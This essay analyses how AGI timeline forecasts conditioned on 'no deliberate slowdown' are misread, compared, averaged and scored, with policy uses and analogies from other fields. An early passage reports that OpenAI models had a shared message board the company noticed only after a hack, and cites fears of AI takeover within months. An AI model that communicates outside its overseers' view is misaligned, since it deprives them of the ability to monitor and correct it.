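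An agreement with China would also need inspections. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's proposals noted that the United States did not set up an agency for on-site inspection of nuclear weapons until 1988, after decades of negotiation, even though everyone already understood what the weapons could do.

The other side expects AI itself to change people's minds, as it has already changed Amodei's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. This had convinced him that investing in safety was not enough and that capabilities had to improve more slowly. Karpf reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, went further in November. According to Mowshowitz, he thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause until alignment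 and security are in much better shape.

Inspections may also be easier for AI than they were for warheads. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of *AI 2040*, about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and devices for checking them would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If Chinese companies depend on American progress as much as the AI Futures Project believes, an American slowdown would slow China too, which weakens the argument that the US would lose its lead by slowing down.

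Events in 2026 partly tested both views. The Hugging Face hack was about as clear a warning as one could expect without anyone being hurt. Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had for months been training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that the company noticed this only after the hack. Many people became far more alarmed, but the response consisted of a letter about preparation, a partial halt at one company and, in the autumn, some voluntary measures. This suggests that another incident of the same size would not lead to a long halt. An attack that killed people might, and so might AI that visibly threatened most office jobs.

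Preparation could make the next response larger. The think tank IFP, which warns against taking any slowdown lightly, proposes setting thresholds in advance for automated AI research that is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources to other uses, such as spreading existing AI more widely. A government with such a rule in place would not have to design a policy during an emergency. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly argues for building the ability to restrain AI. It treats extensive restraint as a real possibility, while accepting that the costs could outweigh the benefits.

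### A range for a year's delay

A reasonable estimate is that a deliberate slowdown has a 5–30% chance of delaying AGI by a year or more, if AGI would otherwise arrive around 2029 or 2030.

The low end is the bottom of the *AI 2040* estimate. Events in 2026 support it: a serious incident, a mass letter and much faster progress together delayed capabilities by days or perhaps weeks. Most of the leaders who now favour pacing still oppose a pause. But an estimate much below 5% would be hard to justify, because it would require near certainty that neither the US nor the Chinese government will react strongly as AI approaches the ability to do most people's jobs. The June order showed that the US government will act against a leading developer without waiting for Congress.

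The high end starts from the top of the *AI 2040* estimate, 20%, and adds a guess of about 10 percentage points for routes that look little like Plan A. These include an American halt that runs for its full year, a strict rule on using new models in AI research, and a treaty that stops development outright. The best reasons for a figure this high are Kokotajlo's greater optimism since July and Amodei's change of mind. Going well above 30% means predicting that governments will, within about three years, do something many times larger than anything they have tried so far.

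The middle of this range is higher than the roughly 10% chance that a war, pandemic or depression delays AGI in the next few years. If a long blockade of Taiwan is as likely as some forecasters think, a deliberate slowdown and an outside shock are about equally likely. But the figure for outside shocks also includes delays shorter than a year, so a deliberate slowdown is probably the more likely cause of a long delay.

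For a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the chance of a year's delay is probably about 5% or lower, because a large slowdown would have to begin within months. For superintelligence, the chance could be well above 30%, because governments would have more time to act and would have seen what AGI can do.

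## How the mismatch distorts comparisons between forecasts

If a deliberate slowdown has a 5–30% chance of delaying AGI by a year or more, and an outside shock has about a 10% chance of delaying it at all, readers who ignore these risks when they compare forecasts will sometimes go wrong. They can make four mistakes:

- reading a conditional date as a prediction of what will happen;
- taking a difference in conditions for a disagreement about technology;
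- averaging forecasts that have different conditions;
- taking a change of condition for a change of mind.

In most real comparisons, though, the condition accounts for less of the gap than other differences do, especially differences in the milestone.

### How a condition gets lost

The November forecast appeared without its condition almost immediately. Lifland and colleagues left it out of their post's title, where they wrote that the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027. In the text, they put "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" in brackets after the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, but didn't repeat it in the next sentence, where they gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Twelve days later, Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, summarised both forecasts without the condition and shortened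 them to a prediction of superintelligence in 2027. If governments agree to a halt next spring, anyone who knows the forecast only from that summary will think it failed.

The omission did not weaken Tadepalli's argument, because he disagrees about the technology. He points out that METR measured how far AI has automated AI research, which is not evidence that an AI that excels at AI research would soon become expert at everything else. He also thinks that extra computing power for experiments explains about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI assistance does. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that if the true speedup were even sevenfold, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI researchers' answers to a similar question about what they would give up imply a speedup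 of only about 1.3 times.

None of these objections depends on the chance of a slowdown, so it would also be a mistake to attribute this dispute to a difference in conditions, even though forecasts often have different ones.

### Averaging

Suppose ten forecasters all believe that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if nothing interrupts it, and a 52% chance overall. If five publish the first number and five publish the second, they seem to disagree by eight percentage points, and their average of 56% matches neither probability they hold. If two of them then switch from publishing 52% to publishing 60%, the average rises to 57.6%. This would look like growing confidence in fast AI progress, although nobody had changed their mind.

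Sarma and colleagues write that prediction markets and compute-centric models both now have central estimates in the 2030s, though they don't average the two. The dates are accurate, but the comparison could suggest that two independent methods agree on one number, even though the modellers left out interruptions and the market traders had reason to include most of them.

An average of forecasts may not mean much even when they share a condition. In August, Lifland and colleagues all forecast when the automated coder would arrive, assuming that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Their 90th percentiles were April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070, respectively. Although the three colleagues used the same model and condition, their medians spanned 26 months and their 90th percentiles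 spanned 40 years.

### The superforecasters and Cotra's model

The best way to measure the effect of the condition would be to ask the same people for both kinds of forecast. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came fairly close. Its organisers asked participants to forecast three of the inputs to Cotra's model: the price of computation, spending on the largest AI experiments and the efficiency of algorithms. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, fed the median superforecaster's answers into the model and got a chance of about 35% that the computation for transformative AI would be affordable by 2070.

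The superforecasters' own forecasts were much lower. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as any scenario in which the world economy grows by more than 15% in a year. The figure was 13% for AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that transforms the world as profoundly.

The model's curve limits how much of the gap interruptions can explain, even though a superforecaster can allow for a war and Cotra's model can't. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 35% by 2070, a rise so slow that losing a few years makes little difference. If every possible world lost five years to wars, depressions or bans, the figure for 2070 would fall only to the model's figure for 2065, which is about 31%. Every world would have to lose about 28 years to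 bring it down to 13%, and 39 years to bring it down to 3.75%.

Permanent stops would lower the figure more, but the superforecasters gave only a 3.85% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, which extends to 6 or 7% by 2070 at the same yearly rate. If every such catastrophe ended AI development permanently, and AI development lost five years in every other scenario, the model's 35% would fall to about 29%. Even on these generous assumptions, interruptions account for about a fifth of the gap between 35% and 3.75%, and about a quarter of the gap between 35% and 13%.

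A ban lasting many decades could explain more of the difference, but it would have to be very likely. Lowering the probability from 35% to 13% would require permanent stops in 63% of the worlds otherwise on course for AGI.

The other causes are easier to find. Hadshar doubts that the superforecasters would have accepted Cotra's assumptions, especially her estimate of how much computation the training would need. Cotra's model also estimates only when that computation would become affordable, whereas the survey asked whether the AI would exist. The definition mattered a great deal as well. The superforecasters thought AGI more than three times as likely as growth above 15%, so most apparently doubted that AGI would transform the economy that quickly. Both answers were unconditional, so the no-catastrophe assumption can't explain any of the difference between them.

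Some of the gap may be noise, because experts in the same tournament gave inconsistent forecasts. They gave a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but only a 10% chance that growth would exceed the same 15% threshold by 2100. The model's inputs were also uncertain. Replacing the median answers with the most conservative plausible medians lowers the model's figure for 2050 from 20% to 7%, while using the most aggressive ones raises it to 32%.

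The superforecasters also underestimated the technology in ways unrelated to catastrophes. They expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Hadshar notes that developers had already exceeded this by 2023. Some of the forecasters had worked from old price data, so they predicted that computation would cost more in the future than it already did. Forecasters this pessimistic about spending and prices would have given late dates for AGI even if they had been certain that no catastrophe would intervene.

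### A current forecast and a current platform date

The November forecasts and the Metaculus forecast differ in milestone, summary statistic and condition. Adjusting for each difference in turn shows how much of the gap it explains.

Lifland and colleagues said only that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. One of their extrapolations gave September 2027, which can serve as a rough median. The Metaculus median for the first general AI system is 38 months later, in November 2030.

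A fairer comparison uses the group's Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is closer to a general system. The forecasters' chances of seeing it before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, so a typical median is around January 2028. That narrows the gap by four months. Both dates are now medians, so this comparison needs no correction for the summary statistic, but others might. For example, a play-money market that copies the Metaculus question has shown an *expected* date in 2036, which is an average over all possible dates. A small chance that AGI takes until the end of the century makes that average much later than the median.

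One can correct for the condition by working out when the Metaculus curve would reach 50% if no interruption occurred. If a general AI system would still arrive on time in a fifth of the cases where an interruption occurs, every ten percentage points of interruption risk moves the median about four months earlier. The table uses the risk ranges from the start of this discussion, which are 5–30% for a deliberate slowdown and roughly 15–37% with outside shocks included.

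| Adjustment | AI Futures Project | Metaculus | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | September 2027 | November 2030 | 38 months |
| Closer milestone | January 2028 | November 2030 | 34 months |
| Medians for both | January 2028 | November 2030 | 34 months |
| No deliberate slowdown | January 2028 | December 2029 to September 2030 | 23–32 months |
| No interruption of any kind | January 2028 | September 2029 to May 2030 | 20–28 months |

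The condition therefore explains between 2 and 14 of the remaining 34 months. This range assumes that the Metaculus forecasters fully accounted for slowdowns and wars. If many of them considered only the technology, the condition should explain fewer months.

At least 20 months of the gap remain, and the difference in milestones probably still explains some of that. The general system on Metaculus has to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, and someone has to announce it publicly. Top-Expert-Dominating AI might do every office job better than people and still be recognizable as an AI in conversation. The choice of tests can make a large difference. Metaculus forecasters expect the first "weakly general" AI system, which faces an easier set of tests, in September 2027. That is more than three years before they expect the general system, even though neither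 question states a condition.

Metaculus's dates don't fit together very well either. Another group of its forecasters expects superintelligence about 28 months after weak AGI. Adding that to the weak AGI date of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the general system. Medians can't strictly be added this way, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for the general system. Still, the inconsistency is about as large as the correction for the no-catastrophe condition.

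The age of the forecasts also matters. After METR's report, Kokotajlo brought his date for a superhuman AI researcher forward by a year or more, so platform forecasters who hadn't yet revised their answers could have dates a year later than his for that reason alone. Any gap that remains after accounting for these differences is a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve, and it could easily be larger than the effect of the no-catastrophe condition.

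### Two survey dates 69 years apart

The 2023 expert survey contains a much larger gap, between 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour. Only the question about high-level machine intelligence assumed that no catastrophe intervenes. That assumption would make the forecast earlier, so the direction of the gap is consistent with this explanation.

The gap is far too large for interruptions to explain. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so they would have given it roughly 30% by 2037. They gave full automation 10% by 2037. To account for the difference, interruptions would have to prevent high-level machine intelligence by 2037, only 14 years after the survey, in about two thirds of the cases where it would otherwise have arrived. Nobody who expected that much disruption would have considered it minor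 enough to assume away.

Grace and colleagues were surprised by the gap, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. They don't know the cause. Besides the condition, they suggest that respondents may not see jobs as bundles of tasks, or that the order of the questions mattered. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that job may well have led them to give a later date for all occupations.

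A third method supports this suspicion. The researchers asked respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance AI had come in their own field, and how long that had taken. Projecting the same pace forward gave a median of 19 more years. That is close to the 24 years from the direct question about machine intelligence and far below the 93 years from the question about jobs.

Readers can also misunderstand what the later date refers to. The survey told respondents to ignore adoption, and AI Impacts defines the milestone as the point when machines "could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply. Sarma and colleagues, however, write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would make the gap unsurprising.

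### The headlines of January 2026

News outlets made a similar error with the AI 2027 forecasters, this time about the summary statistic. After the AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025, the Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. The Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the errors in the coverage.

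Several papers compared 2027, which had been the single most likely year, with a later figure of a different kind, usually the new model's output with every parameter set to its median value. When a forecast is skewed toward later years, the most likely year comes well before the median, so the comparison shows a delay even if the forecaster's views haven't changed. The model's output with median parameters can differ from both, because the uncertainties in a model don't necessarily cancel out.

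Some papers also attributed the default dates on the model's website to Daniel Kokotajlo, but those dates came from Lifland's parameters. Lifland's median for AGI was then about four years later than Kokotajlo's.

Both forecasters did move to later dates. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a shift of about two and a half years if 2028 means the middle of the year. Measuring from the middle of 2027 instead makes the shift look like three and a half years, so roughly a year of that apparent shift is an artefact. Lifland's median moved by about three and a half years, from 2031 to January 2035.

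The newspapers were not entirely to blame. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. They had, however, added a note to the scenario in November 2025 explaining that their medians were later than 2027, and Astral Codex Ten had said so when the scenario was published.

In January, the AI Futures Project described its adjusted forecasts as being about "what will happen in the world". In August, it explained that it had since found that some of its forecasters had been assuming no slowdown. Part of the shift since April 2025 could therefore be a change of condition after all. That part is unlikely to be large, because allowing for slowdowns would probably have moved these dates by months.

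The group's longer history mixes milestones in the same way. Its chart puts Kokotajlo's median at 2050 in early 2020 and at 2030 in November 2020. But the 2050 figure was a rough extrapolation from his 40% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, and the 2030 figure was for the "point of no return", when people lose the ability to change the outcome. Other entries refer to the intelligence explosion or to the automation of nearly all remote jobs. The overall fall from 2070 in 2018 is surely real, but the individual steps are unreliable.

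### Scoring a forecast whose condition fails

An unconditional forecast gets a score whatever happens, as long as someone is there to settle it. A common method is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A strictly conditional forecast is void if its condition fails, so the forecaster gets no score.

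Leaving a conditional forecast unscored when its condition fails works well if everyone agrees that it failed. After a nuclear war, nobody would insist on scoring a forecast that assumed peace. It is much harder to judge whether a mild slowdown counts as a failed condition, and forecasters have an incentive to notice slowdowns mainly when their forecasts were wrong.

The bias can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of 100 events that really have a 50% chance, and 50 of them happen. If all 100 forecasts are scored, the average Brier score is 0.29, worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Now suppose the forecaster persuades people to void half of the 50 misses on the grounds that something slowed AI down. Of the 75 remaining forecasts, 50 came true, or 67%. The average score improves to 0.22, and the forecaster seems almost perfectly calibrated despite being badly overconfident.

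Forecasters can introduce this bias without being dishonest. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 despite a slowdown, people will count the forecast as correct, since the system would presumably have arrived even sooner otherwise. If it doesn't arrive, they will call the forecast void because of the slowdown. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they keep all the hits and drop some of the misses. To score forecasts fairly, people have to void them in both cases or in neither.

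The November forecast could run into this dispute. If no superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027, someone will ask whether Anthropic's postponed pretraining and 14-day waiting period were a "substantial deliberate slowdown". To his credit, Lifland estimated their effect before anyone knew the outcome, and he put the combined delay at little more than two weeks. A delay of that length might account for an arrival in the middle of January 2028, but not one in June.

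His estimates suggest that extending the forecast's deadline by the length of the delay is better than voiding the forecast. Someone still has to estimate the delay, and nobody has estimated, for example, how much Anthropic delayed its models by moving staff to other work.

### Whether the condition has excused any misses

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress, and a catastrophe can't explain that error because it would have slowed progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress.

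Todd was among the forecasters who expected faster progress. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

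Wars, depressions and bans normally delay AI, so a forecaster who predicted progress that was too slow can't blame an interruption. If there had been one, the forecast would have underestimated the technology by even more. Todd explains his own misses by saying he was unsure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last and misjudged how benchmark scores rise. To excuse these misses, the forecasters would have needed the opposite condition, that AI progress would not speed up unexpectedly, which forecasters rarely state.

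The no-catastrophe assumption could excuse only forecasts that were too early, and some were. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and four had failed. Three of the failures were company leaders' predictions that in 2025 AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human and that AI agents would join the workforce. The sample is tiny and limited to the most prominent claims, so it provides little evidence about forecasters in general. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that readers would have done well to expect whatever they promised within six months to take six to 18 months. No war or ban held AI back in 2025, so the assumption doesn't excuse the failed predictions for that year.

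A condition that lists catastrophes, without requiring that they actually delay AI, can excuse a forecast that would have failed anyway. For example, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and COVID-19 began before that deadline. If he had used the wording that the AI 2027 forecasters later chose, which lists a pandemic among the excluded catastrophes, he could have declared his prediction void. Yet the pandemic didn't obviously slow AI, and there is little reason to think that radiologists would have been obsolete without it.

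*AI 2027* assumed no interruption and predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. They treated the shortfall as evidence about AI, although they could have excused it by citing the assumption of no interruption. They calculated that at 65% of the pace, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027.

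Part of the shortfall came from a wrong starting point. By August, Lifland and colleagues had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began, so actual progress was behind the scenario from the first month. But revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. It gave the leading company $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. A shock big enough to explain the slower research would probably have reduced revenue too.

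## Whether forecasters should publish conditional dates

Forecasters disagree about which kind of date to publish. The AI Futures Project publishes conditional dates. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks most people need to know when advanced AI will exist, and worries that many forecasters instead estimate when people could build it if they wanted to. A forecaster could publish both dates, along with the probability of the condition. The right choice depends mostly on who will use the forecast and what they can control.

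### Conditional dates, and a government considering a pause

The AI Futures Project argues that a conditional forecast is more informative than one that tries to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. For a government deciding whether to pause AI, this is clearly right. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it orders a pause, and forecasters consider the two choices equally likely. Their unconditional forecast is 35%. A minister who takes 35% as the risk of doing nothing will badly underestimate that risk, because the figure already includes an even chance of a pause, and may decide against a pause as a result.

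A conditional date also gives the government a baseline for judging policies. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds the waiting period that Amodei proposed for new AI models to the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind. Amodei had argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By simple proportion, a one-year delay would need a waiting period of almost six months. If the baseline already included an unstated allowance for slowdowns, this calculation would count some of the delay twice.

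Conditional dates also separate technical from political judgment. Someone who studies trends in AI capabilities has no special knowledge of what Congress or the Chinese leadership will do. If that person publishes only a combined number, readers can't tell whether a later date reflects disappointing results from a new model or progress at a political summit. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, raised the same problem about the late dates in published forecasts. A forecaster who allows for AGI taking 100 years might think it needs an enormous amount of computation, or might be thinking of a war between the United States and China that destroys civilisation, and these possibilities call for very different plans.

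But a government can't choose whether a pandemic happens, so a forecast that assumes no interruptions gives dates that are too early even for a government deciding whether to order a pause. That government needs a forecast that assumes it won't order a pause but allows for everything it doesn't control, including wars and other countries' decisions. It also needs the forecast to estimate what would happen if it didn't order a pause, rather than describe the worlds where no government becomes alarmed enough to act, because AI may be progressing unusually slowly in those worlds.

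### Unconditional dates, and a pension fund

A pension fund can't stop a war or arrange a treaty, so it should use a forecast that allows for both. Suppose an investment costs $55 and pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2030, and nothing otherwise. If the chance of AGI by then is 60% without interruptions but 52% overall, a fund that uses the 60% figure will expect an average profit of $5, when the investment actually makes an average loss of $3.

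Ord made a broader argument to 80,000 Hours. He said that if a moratorium came and AGI had not arrived by 2040, many forecasters would say they weren't wrong, because people could have built it. He thinks they should forecast what will happen or be very clear that they are doing something else. He sees at least a 10% chance that a treaty or some similar choice prevents AGI until after 2040. A forecast that leaves out this possibility will seem too certain about the next 14 years to anyone who must plan for them.

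A related criticism of *AI 2027* was that its path to superintelligence was too smooth, with no disruptions such as new tariffs on chips or a criminal case against a key executive. Surprises can speed AI up or slow it down, but a ban or a major war could probably delay AGI by more than a technical breakthrough would bring it forward. A forecaster who imagines only the most likely next step will therefore tend to give dates that are too early.

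Another advantage of unconditional dates is that people can score them whatever happens, while a failed condition can void a conditional forecast. Forecasters who publish conditional dates can reduce this problem by also publishing predictions for the next year or so, before an interruption is likely. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027*, and Todd graded 18 months of forecasts by many people. Such grades are rough, and Lifland and Kokotajlo's estimate of AI progress ranged from 58% to 84% of the scenario's pace, depending on how they averaged the predictions. The grades also test only the forecaster's view of the technology, and a good record on benchmarks is little evidence that someone can predict an interruption such as a treaty.

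The pension fund would still want more information than a single unconditional date provides. A war over Taiwan and a treaty between the United States and China might each delay AGI by three years, but the war would do far more damage to the rest of the fund's portfolio.

### Both dates, and a safety researcher

A researcher choosing what to work on has a harder problem than either of the other two users. In the interview, Wiblin defended forecasts of technical feasibility because they give the date by which people must have worked out how to build AI safely or how to agree not to build it. Ord replied that the usefulness of these forecasts depends on the question. A researcher might improve today's methods for aligning AI, or look for fundamentally different methods that could offer better guarantees but take longer to develop. If governments hold AI back until after 2035, the slower project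 has time to succeed, but a researcher who looked only at feasibility forecasts would have ruled it out.

Whether a forecast assumes that nothing slows AI down can change which project a researcher should choose. Suppose a two-year project has a 90% chance of finishing before AGI if nothing slows AI down, and a five-year project has a 25% chance but is worth three times as much if it finishes in time. If finishing the short project in time is worth 1, its expected value is 0.9 and the long project's is 0.75. Now add a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough for either project to finish. The expected values become 0.92 for the short project and 1.2 for the long one, so the researcher should choose the long one.

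For other projects, the conditional date is the right one. Tools for verifying a treaty have to be ready before AGI would arrive without the treaty, so their developers can't count on the extra time it would provide. The cause of the interruption matters too, since a nuclear war might delay AGI for decades but would probably stop the safety research as well. A researcher comparing several projects needs the conditional date, the unconditional date and the chance of each main kind of interruption.

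Publishing all of these also shows where forecasters disagree. Suppose two people each give AGI a 40% chance by 2030, and both think a slowdown would cut the chance to 10%. The first expects a 42% chance without a slowdown and puts the chance of a slowdown at about 5%. The second puts these at 60% and 40%. Their overall forecasts match, but they disagree about both the technology and the politics. If governments credibly ruled out a slowdown, the first forecast would rise by about 2 percentage points and the second by 20.

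Forecasters who leave out the probability of a slowdown make readers guess it, usually with less information. The main objection to publishing it is that the forecasters' own number is largely a guess, but even a range as wide as 5–30% is useful. If AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by a given year without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, that range gives an unconditional chance of between 45% and 57.5%. A group that doesn't trust its own political judgment could use a forecasting platform's estimate and say so.

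Publishing more numbers gives journalists more chances to choose the wrong one, but they already make this mistake when forecasters publish only one or two. For example, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article about the November forecast, gave the no-slowdown condition in the text but not in the headline.

### When a forecast helps cause the slowdown

A published forecast can affect whether its own condition holds. In November Lifland and colleagues used a date conditional on no deliberate slowdown to argue for a pause. The AI company employees who signed the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also began their case with a forecast, that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If governments respond by slowing AI down, the condition will fail partly because people believed the forecast. Readers who remember only the date may then conclude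 that the forecasters raised a false alarm.

It is hard to show that any particular forecast has had this effect. Amodei came to favour a slower pace after seeing faster progress inside the industry, and he might have done so without reading anyone's forecast.

The problem is worse for unconditional forecasts, since forecasters have to allow for how people will react to the number they publish. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. Suppose also that governments have a 10% chance of slowing AI down if the published forecast is zero, and that this chance rises by half a percentage point for every point in the forecast. If forecasters publish 60%, the chance of a slowdown becomes 40% and the true probability of AGI falls to 40%. If they publish 40% instead, the chance of a slowdown is 30% and the true probability is 45%. The only accurate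 forecast is 44%, which produces a 32% chance of a slowdown. In 1954 the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that an accurate forecast of this kind generally exists if people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. To find it for AGI, forecasters would need to know how governments will react, which nobody knows.

The counterfactual figure in this example has the advantage of staying at 60% however governments respond. But a forecast of early AGI might also persuade a government to spend more to build it first. AGI would then arrive sooner, and the assumption of no slowdown doesn't rule that out.

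### Conventions in other fields

Economists, climate scientists and demographers have published conditional projections for decades. They usually state their assumptions much more carefully than AGI forecasters do, but people still misread the projections.

The Congressional Budget Office projects the US federal budget on the assumption that current tax and spending laws generally stay the same. There are some exceptions, such as certain large programmes that are due to expire but that the office assumes Congress will renew. The office says the projection is a benchmark for measuring the effects of new laws, not a prediction. In January 2001 it projected surpluses of $5.6 trillion over the following ten years. Supporters of tax cuts made the expected surpluses one of their main arguments, and Congress cut taxes that year, so the projection helped to change the laws it had assumed would stay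 the same. The government ran deficits of about $6 trillion over the period, mostly because of new laws and partly because of a weaker economy.

Central banks have to assume a path for interest rates when they forecast the economy, even though they set those rates themselves. In November 2022 the Bank of England's main forecast assumed that rates would follow the path financial markets expected, peaking at about 5.25%. On that path the British economy would shrink for two years, and news outlets reported that the Bank expected the longest recession on record. But the Bank's policymakers also indicated that they expected a lower peak, and they published a second forecast with rates held at 3%, in which the economy did better. Rates did reach 5.25%, and the two-year recession never came. Because the Bank had published the path, anyone could see that this condition roughly held and the forecast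 still failed, though energy prices also fell further than expected.

Climate scientists often publish scenarios without probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did this in 2000 with 40 emissions scenarios that assumed no new climate policies. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the following year that policymakers would have to invent their own probabilities. He seems to have been right. In 2020 Hausfather and Peters complained, also in *Nature*, that many people treated a later high-emissions scenario, RCP8.5, as "business as usual", although its developers had meant it to be near the top of the plausible range.

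Demographers have moved towards attaching probabilities to their projections. Britain's Office for National Statistics warns that its population projections are not forecasts and do not try to predict the effects of future policies, but the demographer Nathan Keyfitz observed in the 1970s that readers use projections as forecasts anyway. The United Nations long showed uncertainty through high and low variants, which assume half a child more or fewer per woman than the main projection, but nobody could say how likely those variants were. In 2014 UN demographers and their colleagues instead published a range with a probability, giving an 80% chance that the world would have between 9.6 and 12.3 billion people in 2100.

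These prominent misreadings don't show how often ordinary readers make the same mistake, but they do suggest that stating a condition somewhere in a long document won't keep people from misreading the headline date. An AGI forecaster should put the condition in the same sentence as the date and, if possible, in the title.

### What an AGI forecast should state

A forecast needs at least five statements before readers can compare it with another:

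1. The milestone, defined precisely enough for people to agree on whether it has arrived.
2. The statistic, such as a median or a most likely year, and whether it is a model output or the forecaster's final view. In January, according to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's final median was a year and a half later than the model's for an automated coder but a year and a half earlier for AGI, so readers can't guess even the direction of such an adjustment.
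3. The events the forecast excludes, including how large a delay has to be to count and how long the condition has to hold.
4. The reading of the condition, meaning whether the forecaster discards the futures that contain an excluded event or keeps them and removes the event.
5. The probability that an excluded event happens before the milestone, for several dates.

For example, a forecaster could write: "All things considered, I think there is a 45% chance that AGI, meaning AI able to do virtually all cognitive work as well as people, will exist by the end of 2029, and my median is mid-2030, if nobody deliberately delays AI by more than three months before then. These figures allow for wars, pandemics and depressions. I include futures in which a deliberate delay happens, but estimate when AGI would arrive in them without the delay. I put the chance of such a delay before AGI at 5% by the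 end of 2027, 15% by the end of 2029 and 25% by the end of 2032."

With these numbers, the unconditional chance of AGI by the end of 2029 is between 30% and 45%, assuming deliberate delays never speed AI up. The lower limit applies if all the delays occur in futures that would otherwise have had AGI by then, and push it past that date. If the forecaster had instead discarded the futures with a delay, the lower limit would be 85% of 45%, or about 38%. To narrow either range to a single number, the forecaster would also have to estimate how long the delays would last and which futures they would affect.
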